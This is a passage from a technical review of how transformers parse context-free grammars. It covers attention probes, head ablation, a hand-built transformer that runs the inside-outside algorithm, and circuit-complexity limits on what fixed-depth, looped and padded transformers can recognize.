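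On cfg3f, GPT_uni has a quarter of the divergence of the original GPT-2 design. The bound given earlier for converting divergence into accuracy implies that at least about 76% of the strings it generates are grammatical. Probes also recover nonterminals from it about as well as from the best models.

Allen-Zhu and Li built these networks to find out how much position alone can achieve. Their reading is that it achieves a lot but not enough, since neither network matches relative attention on the harder grammars. Their test with word-like tokens supports this. On cfg3i with 90 overlapping tokens, some of them more common than others, 93% of the strings from the relative-attention model were grammatical, compared with 83% for GPT_pos and 64% for GPT_uni. They add that both fixed networks do much worse on real text. (The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because GPT_uni has hidden states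 of 1,024 numbers instead of 768.)

A network that can't choose where to attend could still parse by controlling what each position sends. For example, the last token of each constituent could write the constituent's label into a certain part of its hidden state, while all other tokens leave that part at zero. A uniform average of that part over 15 tokens would then contain only the labels of constituents that ended there. The average loses their order, but a shorter window that contains only the most recent end can help to recover it. The feed-forward networks can do the remaining computation. Nobody has shown that GPT_uni works like this, but it is one way for a network to use constituents without content-dependent attention.

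Nandakumar and colleagues prove that transformers with position-based attention can predict the next token for a class of layered grammars. Their construction has a separate head in each layer for every possible tree shape, and uses the feed-forward networks to look up the grammar's rules. GPT_uni can't be using this construction on cfg3f, because it has 96 heads, and trees as deep as cfg3f's with two or three branches at each node have up to about 10⁸⁸ shapes.

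GPT_uni is a problem for the argument whether or not it runs a dynamic program. If it does, a network can run one without attending selectively to constituent ends, so the second premise is false. If it doesn't, a network can have readable nonterminals and nearly correct probabilities without dynamic programming, so the probes are much weaker evidence that a network uses it. Either way, the relative-attention model may still use its attention to constituent ends for parsing. Its lower divergence on cfg3f suggests that content-dependent attention is useful for something, but the attention measurements don't establish what.

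### The same language with different attention

Balanced brackets show more exactly how little a task can constrain attention. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate balanced brackets of several types at any length, as long as nesting depth is limited. The network can therefore choose the next closing bracket without singling out the last unmatched open bracket in its attention, as one would expect it to do by analogy with a programmer's stack of open brackets.

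Matching brackets cancel in the average. In the prefix "( [ ] [ ]", each "[" contributes a vector v and each "]" contributes −v, so only "(" remains and the feed-forward network can predict ")". Brackets at different depths contribute in different directions, so the network can identify which open bracket is innermost.

Wen and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, matched pairs must cancel in any network of this type that predicts perfectly at every length. If each pair left a small remainder, inserting enough matched pairs into a prefix would make the remainders outweigh the open bracket's contribution, even though the correct closing bracket would not change. Many attention patterns satisfy this cancellation condition, and most of them do not resemble a stack.

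Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, single-head networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All of the networks predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most didn't have stack-like attention. On the same 16-token prefix, the average squared difference between attention maps from 40 random starting points was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for entirely random attention. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied exactly the type and depth of each bracket, the difference fell to 0.24 for one way of encoding them, so how much the attention maps vary depends heavily on the architecture.

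An attention pattern can also be easy to interpret but irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer network to copy bracket strings, which requires no attention because each output token is the same as the input token at that position. The network still developed heads that attended mainly to closing brackets.

None of this refutes Allen-Zhu and Li. Their statistics cover many heads in a much larger network, whereas the networks trained on brackets were tiny, and bracket strings have no local ambiguity. Allen-Zhu and Li also found the preference for constituent ends on several grammars, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But with a single run per grammar, it is unclear how much the detailed pattern would vary between runs. The results on brackets mean that one can't infer that a network uses a familiar algorithm just because its attention fits that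 algorithm.

Wen and colleagues' approach to long strings is more promising. Their networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, which shows that they hadn't learned an exact procedure. The researchers then added a training penalty for any change in the predictions when a balanced, nested block of brackets was placed in front of the string. This improved performance on long strings. Every correct algorithm must make the same predictions with or without that block, regardless of where its heads attend.

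### Removing attention heads

Researchers can test whether a head matters by setting its output to zero and measuring how much the model's performance drops. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes how the field moved toward such experiments after studies found that attention weights did not reliably show what a network uses. The experiments revealed some specialized heads and much redundancy.

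Redundancy among heads makes ablation results easy to misread. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies four heads in the first layer of a transformer as the basis of one skill. Removing all four cut accuracy on a test of that skill from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads as a control left it at 85%. Removing the original four one at a time left accuracy at 83%, 81%, 77% and 60%. These individual losses add up to only about half of the 69 percentage points lost when all four were removed together. In a transformer trained on a grammar, heads that attend to constituent ends could therefore look unimportant when removed one at a time, even if the network depended on them as a group.

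How important heads with readable patterns seem also depends on whether the rest of the network can adjust when heads are removed. Wen and colleagues compare two studies from 2019 that seem to disagree. In one, researchers disabled heads and left everything else unchanged, and found that the most important heads were usually not the ones with readable patterns. In the other, researchers kept training the network while pruning heads, and most of the surviving heads had recognizable roles. Wen and colleagues think the second method is closer to how heads work together, but the surviving heads may no longer do what they did in the original network.

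Feed-forward networks may do more of the computation than attention does. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) reports experiments that disabled heads and feed-forward networks in a model that changes the syntactic form of sentences. Several heads contributed to each kind of change, and none was a bottleneck. The feed-forward networks accounted for 65% of the total causal effect, and attention for 35%. A study of attention alone could also miss much of the computation in a network trained on a grammar, especially if the feed-forward networks store the rules.

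Nandakumar and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a detailed circuit analysis of transformers trained on context-free grammars was still missing. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task. They suggest using ACDC and EAP, two algorithms that search for the connections a network relies on. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead learn a gate for every attention head at once and sort the heads into those that help with a task, those that interfere and those that are irrelevant. In Llama 3 language models, they found several sets of heads that were each sufficient for a task, and a head's role depended on which others were active. A search for a parsing circuit in a cfg3f model might therefore find several.

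### An experiment on stored results

Finding the important heads would still not show what information they carry. The label swap proposed in the previous section would test whether a stored label affects predictions. Dynamic programming more specifically predicts that a parent should depend on a constituent's label and not on the tokens inside that constituent.

The rules of cfg3f happen to be well suited to a test. An 8 can produce 3 1 1 or 3 3 1, and a 9 can produce 1 2 1. All three have the same length and end in the same token. Put an 8 in the form 1 2 after each of them:

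| Tokens | Constituents | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 1 1 1 2 | 8 8 | 11 |
| 3 3 1 1 2 | 8 8 | 11 |
| 1 2 1 1 2 | 9 8 | 12 |

One test would take a network reading 3 1 1 1 2 and replace the information that attention carries from the third token to the fifth with the information it carries there in 3 3 1 1 2 or 1 2 1 1 2. If the network combines stored labels, information from 3 3 1 1 2 should make no difference, because it also comes from an 8. Information from 1 2 1 1 2 should turn the parent from an 11 into a 12 and change the later predictions to match. A network that matches patterns of tokens would probably respond to both replacements.

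Local ambiguity complicates this, since the same tokens may belong to other groupings. The experimenters would have to choose prefixes in which the intended grouping is very probable. They would then have to compare the network's new predictions with those of an exact parser after the same change to its chart. They would also have to block other routes by which information from the original tokens could reach later positions, or the network might reconstruct the old label.

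Another test could check whether a network stores the less likely entries in the chart as well as its best guess. In Grammar A, deleting the entry for Y after "a b" should lower the probability of d from 0.1 to 0 and raise that of c to 1. Deleting the entry for X should lower the probability of c to 0 and raise that of d to 1. A network that stored only its best guess would have no separate entry for Y to delete.

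Both experiments should cover several training runs and intervene on groups of heads. They should also include GPT_uni, where the attention weights are fixed, so the experimenters would instead change the information passed on from each position. If the replacements had the predicted effects in the relative-attention model but not in GPT_uni, that would be evidence that content-dependent attention is part of a parsing algorithm. If they had those effects in both models, the two networks would be reusing stored constituents in different ways, only one of which is attention to constituent ends. If they had those effects in neither, the labels that probes read accurately would probably be a by-product of some other computation.

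## Building a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm

Working out which algorithm a trained network runs is hard, so Zhao and colleagues instead chose a transformer's weights by hand to make it run the inside-outside algorithm. The size of this transformer gives some idea of whether a model like BERT could run the algorithm too. They also proved that the algorithm makes the best possible predictions of masked words, and they probed trained models for the quantities the algorithm computes.

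### The construction

As in BERT, every position can attend to every other. Each position's hidden state has entries for the inside and outside probabilities of every nonterminal over the spans that start or end there. At the input, only the entries for single tokens are filled, with the probability that each nonterminal produces that token. Each early layer then computes inside probabilities for spans one token longer than the previous layer did. Once the whole string has its inside probability, the later layers compute outside probabilities, starting with the longest spans and finishing with single tokens. A string of n tokens takes n − 1 layers for the inside probabilities, one layer in the middle, and n − 1 for the outside probabilities, or 2n − 1 in all.

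The attention scores compute the inside probabilities. For a span from position i to position k, position i already holds the inside probabilities of the shorter spans that start there, and position k holds those of the shorter spans that end there. Each way of splitting the span into two parts matches one entry from i with one entry from k. For each nonterminal A, one head has a query matrix containing the rule probabilities P(A → B C), arranged so that the dot product of i's query and k's key multiplies exactly the pairs whose spans meet without a gap or an overlap, and adds up the products. The resulting score is the inside probability of A over the span.

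Position i must attend only to position k during this step, so the query matrix subtracts a large constant from the score of every other position. This makes those scores negative, and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, then removes them.

For "a a a" under Grammar B, the network has five layers:

| Layer | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Input | inside of each token: 0.6 |
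| 1 | inside of tokens 1–2 and 2–3: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 |
| 2 | inside of tokens 1–3: 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.144 + 0.144 × 0.6) = 0.06912 |
| 3 | sets outside of tokens 1–3 to 1; copies inside values to neighboring positions |
| 4 | outside of tokens 1–2 and 2–3: 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24 |
| 5 | outside of token 1: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.144 × 1 = 0.1152 |

In layer 2, position 1 holds 0.6 for token 1 and 0.144 for tokens 1–2, while position 3 holds 0.6 for token 3 and 0.144 for tokens 2–3. A single comparison of these two positions covers both parse trees. The copying in layer 3 is necessary because a span's sibling ends just before the span or begins just after it, so the sibling's inside probability is one position away from where the outside calculation needs it. In layer 5 the other two tokens also come out at 0.1152. (Zhao and colleagues assume that a nonterminal produces either words or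 other nonterminals. Grammar B's S does both, but this doesn't affect the calculation.)

This version uses absolute positions and needs four attention heads per nonterminal. Two heads compute outside probabilities for spans that start at a position, and two for spans that end there. In each pair, one head handles siblings on the left and the other handles siblings on the right. Another version uses relative positions and needs only one head per nonterminal. It stores a span's inside probabilities only at the position where the span ends, and its outside probabilities only where it starts.

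The relative-position version also attends differently. To compute the inside probability of tokens 1–3, position 3 attends to both earlier positions. Its score for each position is the contribution of the split after that token. The split after token 2 contributes 0.4 × 0.144 × 0.6 = 0.03456, and the split after token 1 also contributes 0.03456. The head adds these scores, which are the probabilities of the two parse trees.

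One exact implementation has the start of a span attend to its end, and another has the end of a span attend to the ends of all its possible left-hand parts. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for something like the second pattern when they measured attention between constituent ends. A network that used the first pattern could fail their test even though it ran the same algorithm.

### What it would take for English

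For a grammar with N nonterminals and strings of length up to n, the absolute-position version needs 4N attention heads per layer and hidden states of (4N + 1)n numbers. The relative-position version needs N heads and hidden states of 2Nn + 1 numbers. Both work for any PCFG whose rules have the binary form that CKY requires.

Zhao and colleagues fitted a PCFG to the Penn Treebank that has about 1,600 nonterminals. The average sentence has about 25 words, which gives these sizes:

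| Network | Layers | Heads per layer | Numbers per hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 49 | 6,400 | about 160,000 |
| Relative positions | 49 | 1,600 | about 80,000 |
| BERT | 12 | 12 | 768 |

BERT is clearly not running either version on a grammar of this size.

The constructed networks also use a different attention function from real transformers, which apply a softmax that rescales the scores to add up to 1. In the calculation for tokens 1–3, a softmax would turn the scores of the two splits into weights of one half each, losing the total of 0.06912 that the layer has to compute. A softmax network might compute the products in some other way, perhaps with its feed-forward layers, but the proofs don't cover that.

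Numerical precision is another practical obstacle. The construction stores probabilities rather than their logarithms, and the probability of a whole sentence is tiny. In the grammar that Jumelet and Zuidema derived from English books, the lowest possible causal perplexity is 183, so a typical 25-word sentence has a probability of about 183⁻²⁵, or 10⁻⁵⁷. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can't represent values that small, so a working version would have to rescale the values during the computation.

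### Compression to 15 heads

Zhao and colleagues then asked how much of this a network could leave out. Most of the 1,600 nonterminals are rare, so they kept only the most frequent ones: 10, 20 or 40 of those that produce other nonterminals, and 45 of the 720 that produce words. (The 45 matter only for outside probabilities. The inside probability of a single word comes straight from the grammar and takes no heads.)

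They also used the fact that the probabilities of different nonterminals tend to rise and fall together. For each span length, they collected the 20 probabilities of every span in the training sentences and found the 15 weighted combinations that capture most of the variation. The network computes only those 15 numbers and reconstructs approximate values for all 20 from them. The heads for different nonterminals share a key matrix and differ only in their queries, so one head can compute a whole combination with the combination's weights built into its query.

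Two measures, F1 and perplexity, show the drop in performance. F1 combines the share of predicted constituents that are correct with the share of true constituents that the parser finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 scores here are averages over real sentences from a part of the treebank that was not used to build the grammar. Perplexity is measured on single masked words in 200 sentences generated from the grammar.

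| Nonterminals kept | Heads per layer | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1,600 | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| 20, combined into 15 | 15 | 71.3 | 55.5 |
| 20, combined into 10 | 10 | 65.3 | 57.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 60.3 | 59.6 |

The version with 15 heads loses 7.4 points of F1, or 9.4% of the original score, and its perplexity is 9.3% higher. (The paper's theorem gives 8.6% for the perplexity increase, but that is the figure for 20 heads. An appendix gives 9.29% for 20 heads, so the two figures seem to be swapped.) For comparison, a trivial parser that attaches everything to the right scores less than 40. With 10 heads, combining nonterminals scores five points of F1 higher than dropping them.

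The combinations have to differ for each span length, since using one set for all lengths did worse. The compressed network therefore isn't simply running the algorithm on a smaller grammar.

With 15 heads, each hidden state needs 275 + 40n numbers for a sentence of n words, or 1,275 for 25 words. Real models can have hidden states of that size, although the head counts aren't quite comparable, because each head in the proof compares entire hidden states, whereas each of BERT's 12 heads compares vectors of only 64 numbers.

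Compression doesn't reduce the number of layers, which rises slightly to 2n + 1 because 15 heads need three layers to compute the outside probabilities of the 45 nonterminals that produce words. A 25-word sentence therefore needs 51 layers. Zhao and colleagues say they don't know how to reduce this to BERT's 12, but they consider it acceptable because GPT-3 has 96 layers. A model with 96 layers could still only handle sentences of up to 47 words.

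For the grammars that Allen-Zhu and Li used, the number of layers is by far a bigger problem than the number of heads. cfg3f has 16 nonterminals, and putting its rules into binary form would add at most a few dozen more, so the number of heads is manageable. But a string of median length has 247 tokens, for which the construction needs 493 layers.

Shallower networks are possible in special cases. Garnier-Brun and colleagues designed an idealized network that handles 16 tokens in four layers when every parse tree has the same known shape, whereas the general construction would take 31. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* proves that if the task is only to decide whether a string is grammatical, the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the string's length, given enough blank tokens as working space.

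### Why the algorithm predicts masked words optimally

Suppose the training program hides the token at position i and leaves the others visible. Some nonterminal A must have produced the hidden token. The probability that the grammar generates all the visible tokens with an A at position i is, by definition, the outside probability of A there. Given A, the choice of word depends only on A's own rules, because the grammar is context-free. The probability of the visible tokens together with word w is therefore the sum of outside(A, i) × P(A → w) over all A. To turn this into a prediction, divide by the total over all words:

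P(w | visible tokens) = Σ_A P(A → w) × outside(A, i) / Σ_B outside(B, i)

The denominator is this simple because a nonterminal that produces words produces nothing else, so its word probabilities add up to 1.

In Grammar A, the helper symbols C and D produce the tokens c and d. When the last token of "a b c" is hidden, the outside probability at that position is 0.9 for C and 0.1 for D. The formula therefore predicts c with probability 0.9 and d with probability 0.1, which is the best possible prediction given only "a b" and the fact that one token is missing.

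In practice, many tokens are masked at once, which the proof handles by changing the grammar. If each token has a 15% chance of being masked, the proof gives every word-producing nonterminal a new rule that produces the mask symbol with probability 0.15, and multiplies its other word probabilities by 0.85. Masked sentences are then ordinary strings of the new grammar, so the inside-outside algorithm works on them as before. The training loss scores each masked token separately, so the joint probability of several masked tokens isn't needed.

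As in causal training, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Inside-outside computes the true probabilities, so no predictor can have a lower average loss than one that uses it.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that this pushes training toward the algorithm, or at least toward the quantities it computes. But different computations can produce the same predictions, as the counter for Grammar B showed. Listing every parse tree and adding up their probabilities would give equally optimal predictions, though it would be hopelessly slow. The construction also proves only that certain weights exist, not that gradient descent finds them. Trained transformers could therefore do something else, even if inside-outside is optimal and a transformer can run it.

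They may also stop short of the optimum. The best masked model that Jumelet and Zuidema trained had an excess perplexity of 11%, and its log probabilities accounted for 93% of the variation in the grammar's. Models with more layers, up to 20, came closer, but a considerable gap remained. The RoBERTa models (a variant of BERT) that Zhao and colleagues trained mostly reached a validation perplexity of about 105, roughly twice the exact algorithm's 50.8. That comparison is less fair because the 50.8 is for sentences with a single masked word, and hiding more words makes each one harder to predict.

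An 11% gap is consistent with a rather different computation. The 15-head approximation ignores nearly all of the nonterminals, yet it is only 9.3% above the optimum on its own grammar.

### Looking for the algorithm in trained models

Zhao and colleagues tested what transformers actually learn from training by generating 10 million sentences from their English PCFG and training RoBERTa models on them. The models had 1 to 12 layers and 3 to 24 attention heads per layer.

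Their tree probe looks at pairs of neighboring words. Each pair has a lowest common ancestor, the smallest constituent that contains both words, and the probe predicts how the depth of this ancestor changes from one pair to the next. A simple procedure can then rebuild the tree. The probe's input is the hidden state of the word in question and that of the end-of-sentence marker. One version is linear and the other is a two-layer network with 16 hidden units. These are the F1 scores for the model with 12 layers and 12 heads, using whichever layer gave the best result:

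| Probe trained on | Tested on | Linear probe | Two-layer probe | Exact algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | Synthetic sentences | 71.3 | 73.7 | 81.6 |
| Real sentences | Real sentences | 69.3 | 71.3 | 78.8 |
| Synthetic sentences | Real sentences | 64.3 | 67.0 | 78.8 |

The exact algorithm, with the true grammar, gets only 81.6 on synthetic sentences because the grammar is globally ambiguous, so 73.7 is high. The last row is the most demanding test because neither the language model nor the probe was trained on real sentences. The two-layer probe still scored 67.0.

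The same probe scored only 39.1 on synthetic sentences when it read the vectors that enter the first layer, so the rest of its score seems to come from how the model processes context. But a stronger baseline in the paper's appendix gave the two-layer probe the input vectors of three adjacent words, without using the trained layers. It scored 62.7 on synthetic sentences, 63.9 on real ones, and 57.0 when it was trained on synthetic sentences and tested on real ones. These scores are only 7 to 11 points below those of the probes on the full model.

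F1 makes this possible because it counts every constituent equally and most constituents are short. In a perfectly balanced binary tree, half have two words. Zhao and colleagues point this out, and it is a good reason to give more weight to their other probe, which treats each span length separately.

That probe reads the last-layer hidden states at the two ends of a span and predicts the span's marginal probability, which is the product of its inside and outside probabilities, for whichever nonterminal has the highest value. (They divide by the highest value in the sentence, so that the target doesn't depend on how probable the sentence is.) For the control task, they gave every pair of end words a random number and trained the same probes to predict it. The table gives the correlation between prediction and target on real sentences:

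| Span length | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | .88 | .79 | .69 | .62 | .51 |
| Linear probe, control task | .62 | .55 | .53 | .60 | .58 |
| Two-layer probe | .93 | .90 | .86 | .79 | .77 |
| Two-layer probe, control task | .66 | .66 | .69 | .66 | .68 |

For short spans, both probes do far better on the real task than on the control. The advantage shrinks as spans get longer. At ten words, the linear probe scores lower on the real probabilities (.51) than on the control's random numbers (.58). The two-layer probe scores .77 on the real task and .68 on the control, a selectivity of only .09. This is weak evidence that the model represents the probabilities of long spans, where a parser would be most useful.

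For the tree probe, the control task gives each word one of three random labels. The linear version is more selective, with an advantage of up to .21 in accuracy, compared with .16 for the two-layer version. The more selective probe therefore differs between the experiments, even though the hidden states come from the same model.

The correlations have another weakness. Most spans in a sentence have a probability close to zero of being constituents, so a probe that merely separated likely constituents from the rest would correlate well with the true probabilities. Rank correlation, which also depends on the order of the improbable spans, was .71 for the two-layer probe on two-word spans and .43 on ten-word spans. The probe also can't show whether the model computes the inside and outside probabilities separately, because its target is their product, the algorithm's final output.

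The two-layer probe was trained on synthetic sentences, but its correlation hardly fell when it predicted span probabilities in real ones. It is therefore unlikely to have learned only quirks of the synthetic text.

The results for different layers fit the construction poorly. After four layers, the constructed network has no information about spans longer than five words. In the trained 12-layer model, the tree score had nearly stopped rising by layer 3 or 4. A model with only three layers scored 72.6 with the two-layer probe, and its perplexity was no worse than that of the 12-layer model. The trained models therefore don't work through spans one length at a time.

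In the trained models, heads in later layers generally attend to more distant words, which loosely resembles the constructed network's progression from short spans to long ones. But heads in the same layer attend over many different distances, whereas each layer of the constructed network handles a single span length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their construction can't explain this, and that the models may use "some mechanism far from the Inside-Outside algorithm" whose hidden states happen to contain the marginal probabilities.

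Jumelet and Zuidema found that their part-of-speech probe did worse on tokens for which the masked model's probabilities were further from the grammar's, with a rank correlation of −0.51. They conclude that a competent language model has to represent parts of speech. We would also expect this correlation if some tokens were harder than others for both the probe and the model.

### Extensions to causal models

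Zhao and colleagues left causal models such as GPT for later work. The inside layers in the relative-position version of their construction carry over unchanged, because they attend only to earlier tokens. A span's sibling can be on either side, so the outside layers attend in both directions, which a causal model can't do.

It doesn't always have to. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, considers the task of predicting the last token of a string from all the others. The last token belongs to the right-hand child at every branching of the tree. Only spans that end at the last position matter, then, and their siblings all lie to the left. For binary rules, half of the outside recurrence disappears:

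outside(A, i, n) = Σ P(B → C A) × inside(C, h, i) × outside(B, h, n)

A causal model could carry out this calculation, because the outside probability on the right belongs to a longer span that ends at the same position, and the inside probability belongs to a span that ended earlier.

Next-token prediction is harder because the model doesn't know where the string will end, so the exact answer involves prefix probabilities. Pasti and colleagues compute the prefix probability once and differentiate it, which gives the values for all possible next tokens together, instead of running a prefix parser once for every token in the vocabulary. They prove that this takes at most about four times as long as parsing the prefix, and they describe the method as closely related to the outside algorithm. This gives causal models a counterpart to the result for masked words, but it is an algorithm for an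 ordinary computer and doesn't specify the heads and layers that a transformer would need.

Parley trained GPT-2-style models to predict the last token of strings from a layered grammar. The grammar had three rewriting steps, eight symbols per level, and rules that produce two or three symbols, so tree shapes varied. The test strings all had 27 tokens, which requires a three-symbol rule at every node. Only about one training string in 8,000 had that shape, but a six-layer model still matched the loss of the exact algorithm.

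Zhao and colleagues' construction would need 53 layers for a string of 27 tokens. A network needs far fewer layers for a layered grammar because it can compute all the constituents of one level in a single step, whatever their length. Six layers are enough for one pass up the tree and one pass down. A three-layer model with roughly as many parameters as the six-layer one never reached the optimum, even after about 10 million training steps. A 12-layer model performed practically the same as the six-layer one.

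Parley's probes suggest that the models do perform the two passes. In both the 6-layer and the 12-layer model, a linear probe could read the nonterminal just below the root from the end of its constituent by the middle layer. A probe that predicted the missing token from the final position then kept improving through the second half of the network until it reached the optimum. For models trained only on trees of one fixed shape, three layers were enough, and there was no separate second stage.

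This is better evidence for inside-outside than the RoBERTa results, because the probes track the computation through the layers and the comparison with fixed trees shows that the pattern depends on the task. But the evidence still comes entirely from probes, which test for the labels of constituents in the correct tree, not for inside probabilities or rejected candidates. The 12-layer model also uses 12 layers to do what the other model does in six, so a layer can't correspond to one fixed step of the algorithm.

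*A theory of platonic representations in language models* describes a theoretical network for causal models that predict every token, but only for trees of a fixed shape. Its early layers pass beliefs about nonterminals up the tree, with unseen tokens averaged out, and its later layers pass them down to the next token. For a tree with L levels of rules, this takes 2L − 1 layers, regardless of context length. The researchers compared this network with trained eight-layer transformers, using pairs of artificial languages that share their upper rules but differ in their lower ones, so that every sentence has a translation. In both the theoretical and the trained networks, the hidden states for a sentence and its translation were most alike in the middle layers. The theoretical network matched the trained ones most closely when it halved each upward message at every layer after use instead of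 deleting it at once.

Fixed trees also allow a shortcut of L + 1 steps, which replaces the downward pass with one final update and makes equally good predictions. The hidden states of some trained transformers matched the two-pass algorithm and those of others matched the shortcut, depending on how many sentences they had trained on and how often those sentences mixed the two languages.

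## What transformers of a given size can parse

The inside-outside construction needs 493 layers for a typical cfg3f string, but trained 12-layer networks predict such strings very accurately. They may be approximating, or they may use an algorithm with fewer consecutive steps. Theorists have studied which languages a transformer could recognize with the best possible weights, where recognizing a language means accepting every string in it and rejecting all others. Training can't solve a problem that no weights solve, and it may fail to find weights that work even when they exist.

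Limits on recognition also apply to exact prediction, because a network that predicted next-token probabilities exactly could be used as a recognizer. A string belongs to the language if each of its tokens, and the end marker after them, has a probability above zero.

### Shallow circuits

Researchers usually study these limits by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the languages that circuits of some fixed depth can recognize if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length. Each gate in these circuits computes AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether at least half of its inputs are 1).

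A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles such a circuit. A longer string gives each layer more positions, but the layer processes them in parallel, so the number of consecutive steps stays the same. Several proofs show that fixed-depth transformers are in TC⁰ under various assumptions about numerical precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical levels.

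A second class, NC¹, lets circuit depth grow with the logarithm of the string's length but allows each gate only two inputs. NC¹ contains all of TC⁰, and most theorists believe it contains more, but this has not been proven.

True Boolean formulas, such as (1 ∨ 0) ∧ 1, form a context-free language, since a grammar can have one nonterminal for true formulas and another for false ones. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1987 proof that evaluating Boolean formulas is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a fixed-depth transformer could recognize the true formulas at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Theorists have proved both the limit on transformers and the hardness of the formulas, but the conclusion that fixed-depth transformers can't recognize all context-free languages depends on the conjecture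 that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

The difficulty doesn't come from nesting. Checking whether a list of instructions for rearranging five objects returns them to their original order involves no nesting, but it is as hard as formula evaluation. A finite automaton can do it with 120 states, one for each arrangement. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that fixed-depth transformers can't simulate automata of this kind unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. But fixed-depth transformers can recognize balanced brackets of several types, however deeply they nest.

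These limits apply only when strings can be arbitrarily long. For any maximum length, such as 512 tokens, a large enough network of fixed depth can get every string right, so the limits can't explain a failure on a particular 300-token string. They also apply only to networks that answer immediately. According to the survey, transformers that can first write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, which include recognizing any context-free language.

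### Repeated layers and blank tokens

A transformer can also take more steps without writing anything if it is looped, meaning that it runs the same block of layers several times. Another modification, padding, adds blank tokens to the end of the input, and the network can use their hidden states as storage. *Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that padding adds workspace while looping adds consecutive steps, and that no polynomial amount of padding takes a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC⁰.

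Jerad, Svete and colleagues prove in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* that transformers with looped layers and padding tokens can recognize every context-free language. For a string of N tokens, the number of loops grows as log N and the number of padding tokens as N⁶. Each grammar has its own transformer, whose weights work for strings of any length.

Parsing in so few steps is difficult because parse trees can be lopsided. Under Grammar B, one tree for eight a's splits off a single token at every branching, so its seven branchings are nested one inside another. A parser that only combines finished constituents would have to go through them one at a time.

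Jerad and colleagues avoid this by cutting the tree in the middle. They check separately whether S can produce tokens 5–8 and whether S can produce tokens 1–4 followed by another S. The second check concerns a tree with a gap, which an ordinary chart has no entry for. If both checks succeed, S can produce the whole string. The checks are independent, so the network can do both at once, and it can cut each half again in the same way.

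By a theorem from 1869, every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size. Isolating that node takes up to two cuts, so the number of rounds is at most about 2 log₂(2N), plus a constant. For a 247-token cfg3f string, that is 18 rounds plus the constant, compared with 247 for CKY. Each round takes several layers, so 18 rounds still wouldn't fit into GPT-2's 12 layers.

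The right place to cut an entry isn't known in advance, so the network checks every possible cut in parallel, using one padding token for each combination of entry and cut. An entry with a gap has four boundaries, two for the outer span and two for the gap, so there are about N⁴ such entries. Each can be cut at any span that lies inside the outer span and contains the gap. This adds two more boundaries, bringing the total to about N⁶ padding tokens.

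### Why ambiguity takes space

Unambiguous languages, which have a grammar that gives every string at most one parse tree, need much less padding. This table compares the requirements, with rough sizes for 247 tokens that ignore constant factors:

| Languages | Padding | Loops | Padding for 247 tokens | Loops for 247 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free | N⁶ | log N | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 8 |
| Unambiguous | N³ | log² N | 15 million | 63 |
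| Unambiguous and linear | N² | log N | 61,000 | 8 |

(A linear grammar has at most one nonterminal on the right-hand side of each rule. Palindromes are an example. The figures assume that some heads can attend in both directions. With purely causal attention, each construction needs another factor of N in padding.)

The construction for unambiguous languages uses a 1991 algorithm that fills an ordinary chart, starting with single tokens. In each round, it looks for entries that are missing only one of their two parts. For example, once it has confirmed that S can produce token 1, S over tokens 1–3 depends only on S over tokens 2–3, so it draws an arrow from the larger entry to the smaller one. It then confirms every entry whose chain of arrows leads to a confirmed entry. One round can be enough for a long, lopsided tree, and about log N rounds are enough for any tree.

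In an unambiguous grammar, at most one chain connects any two entries. The entries reachable from a given starting point therefore form a tree, which a network can check in about log N steps. Log N rounds of this take about log² N steps in total.

With grammar B, the reachable entries do not form a tree, because several chains can lead to the same entry. In "a a a", two chains lead from S over the whole string to S over the middle token, one through tokens 2–3 and the other through tokens 1–2, and they correspond to the two parse trees. In a string of twenty a's, 92,378 chains lead from the whole string to the tenth token in the first round alone. Turning the entries into a tree would mean copying an entry once for every chain. Recording which pairs of entries are connected avoids the copying, but there are about N⁴ pairs. These pairs are the entries with gaps from the general construction,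 and checking every intermediate point brings the total back to N⁶.

Only global ambiguity causes this problem. Local ambiguity leaves unused entries in the chart, but it doesn't create extra chains between the used ones. In trained networks, though, local ambiguity was a large part of what made cfg3f hard. An ambiguous grammar can also generate an unambiguous language. Grammar B, for example, generates all strings of a's, and the rules S → a S and S → a generate the same strings with one tree each. The construction with N⁶ padding tokens is needed only for languages that have no unambiguous grammar, and even for these, the theorem shows that N⁶ tokens are enough, not that they are necessary.

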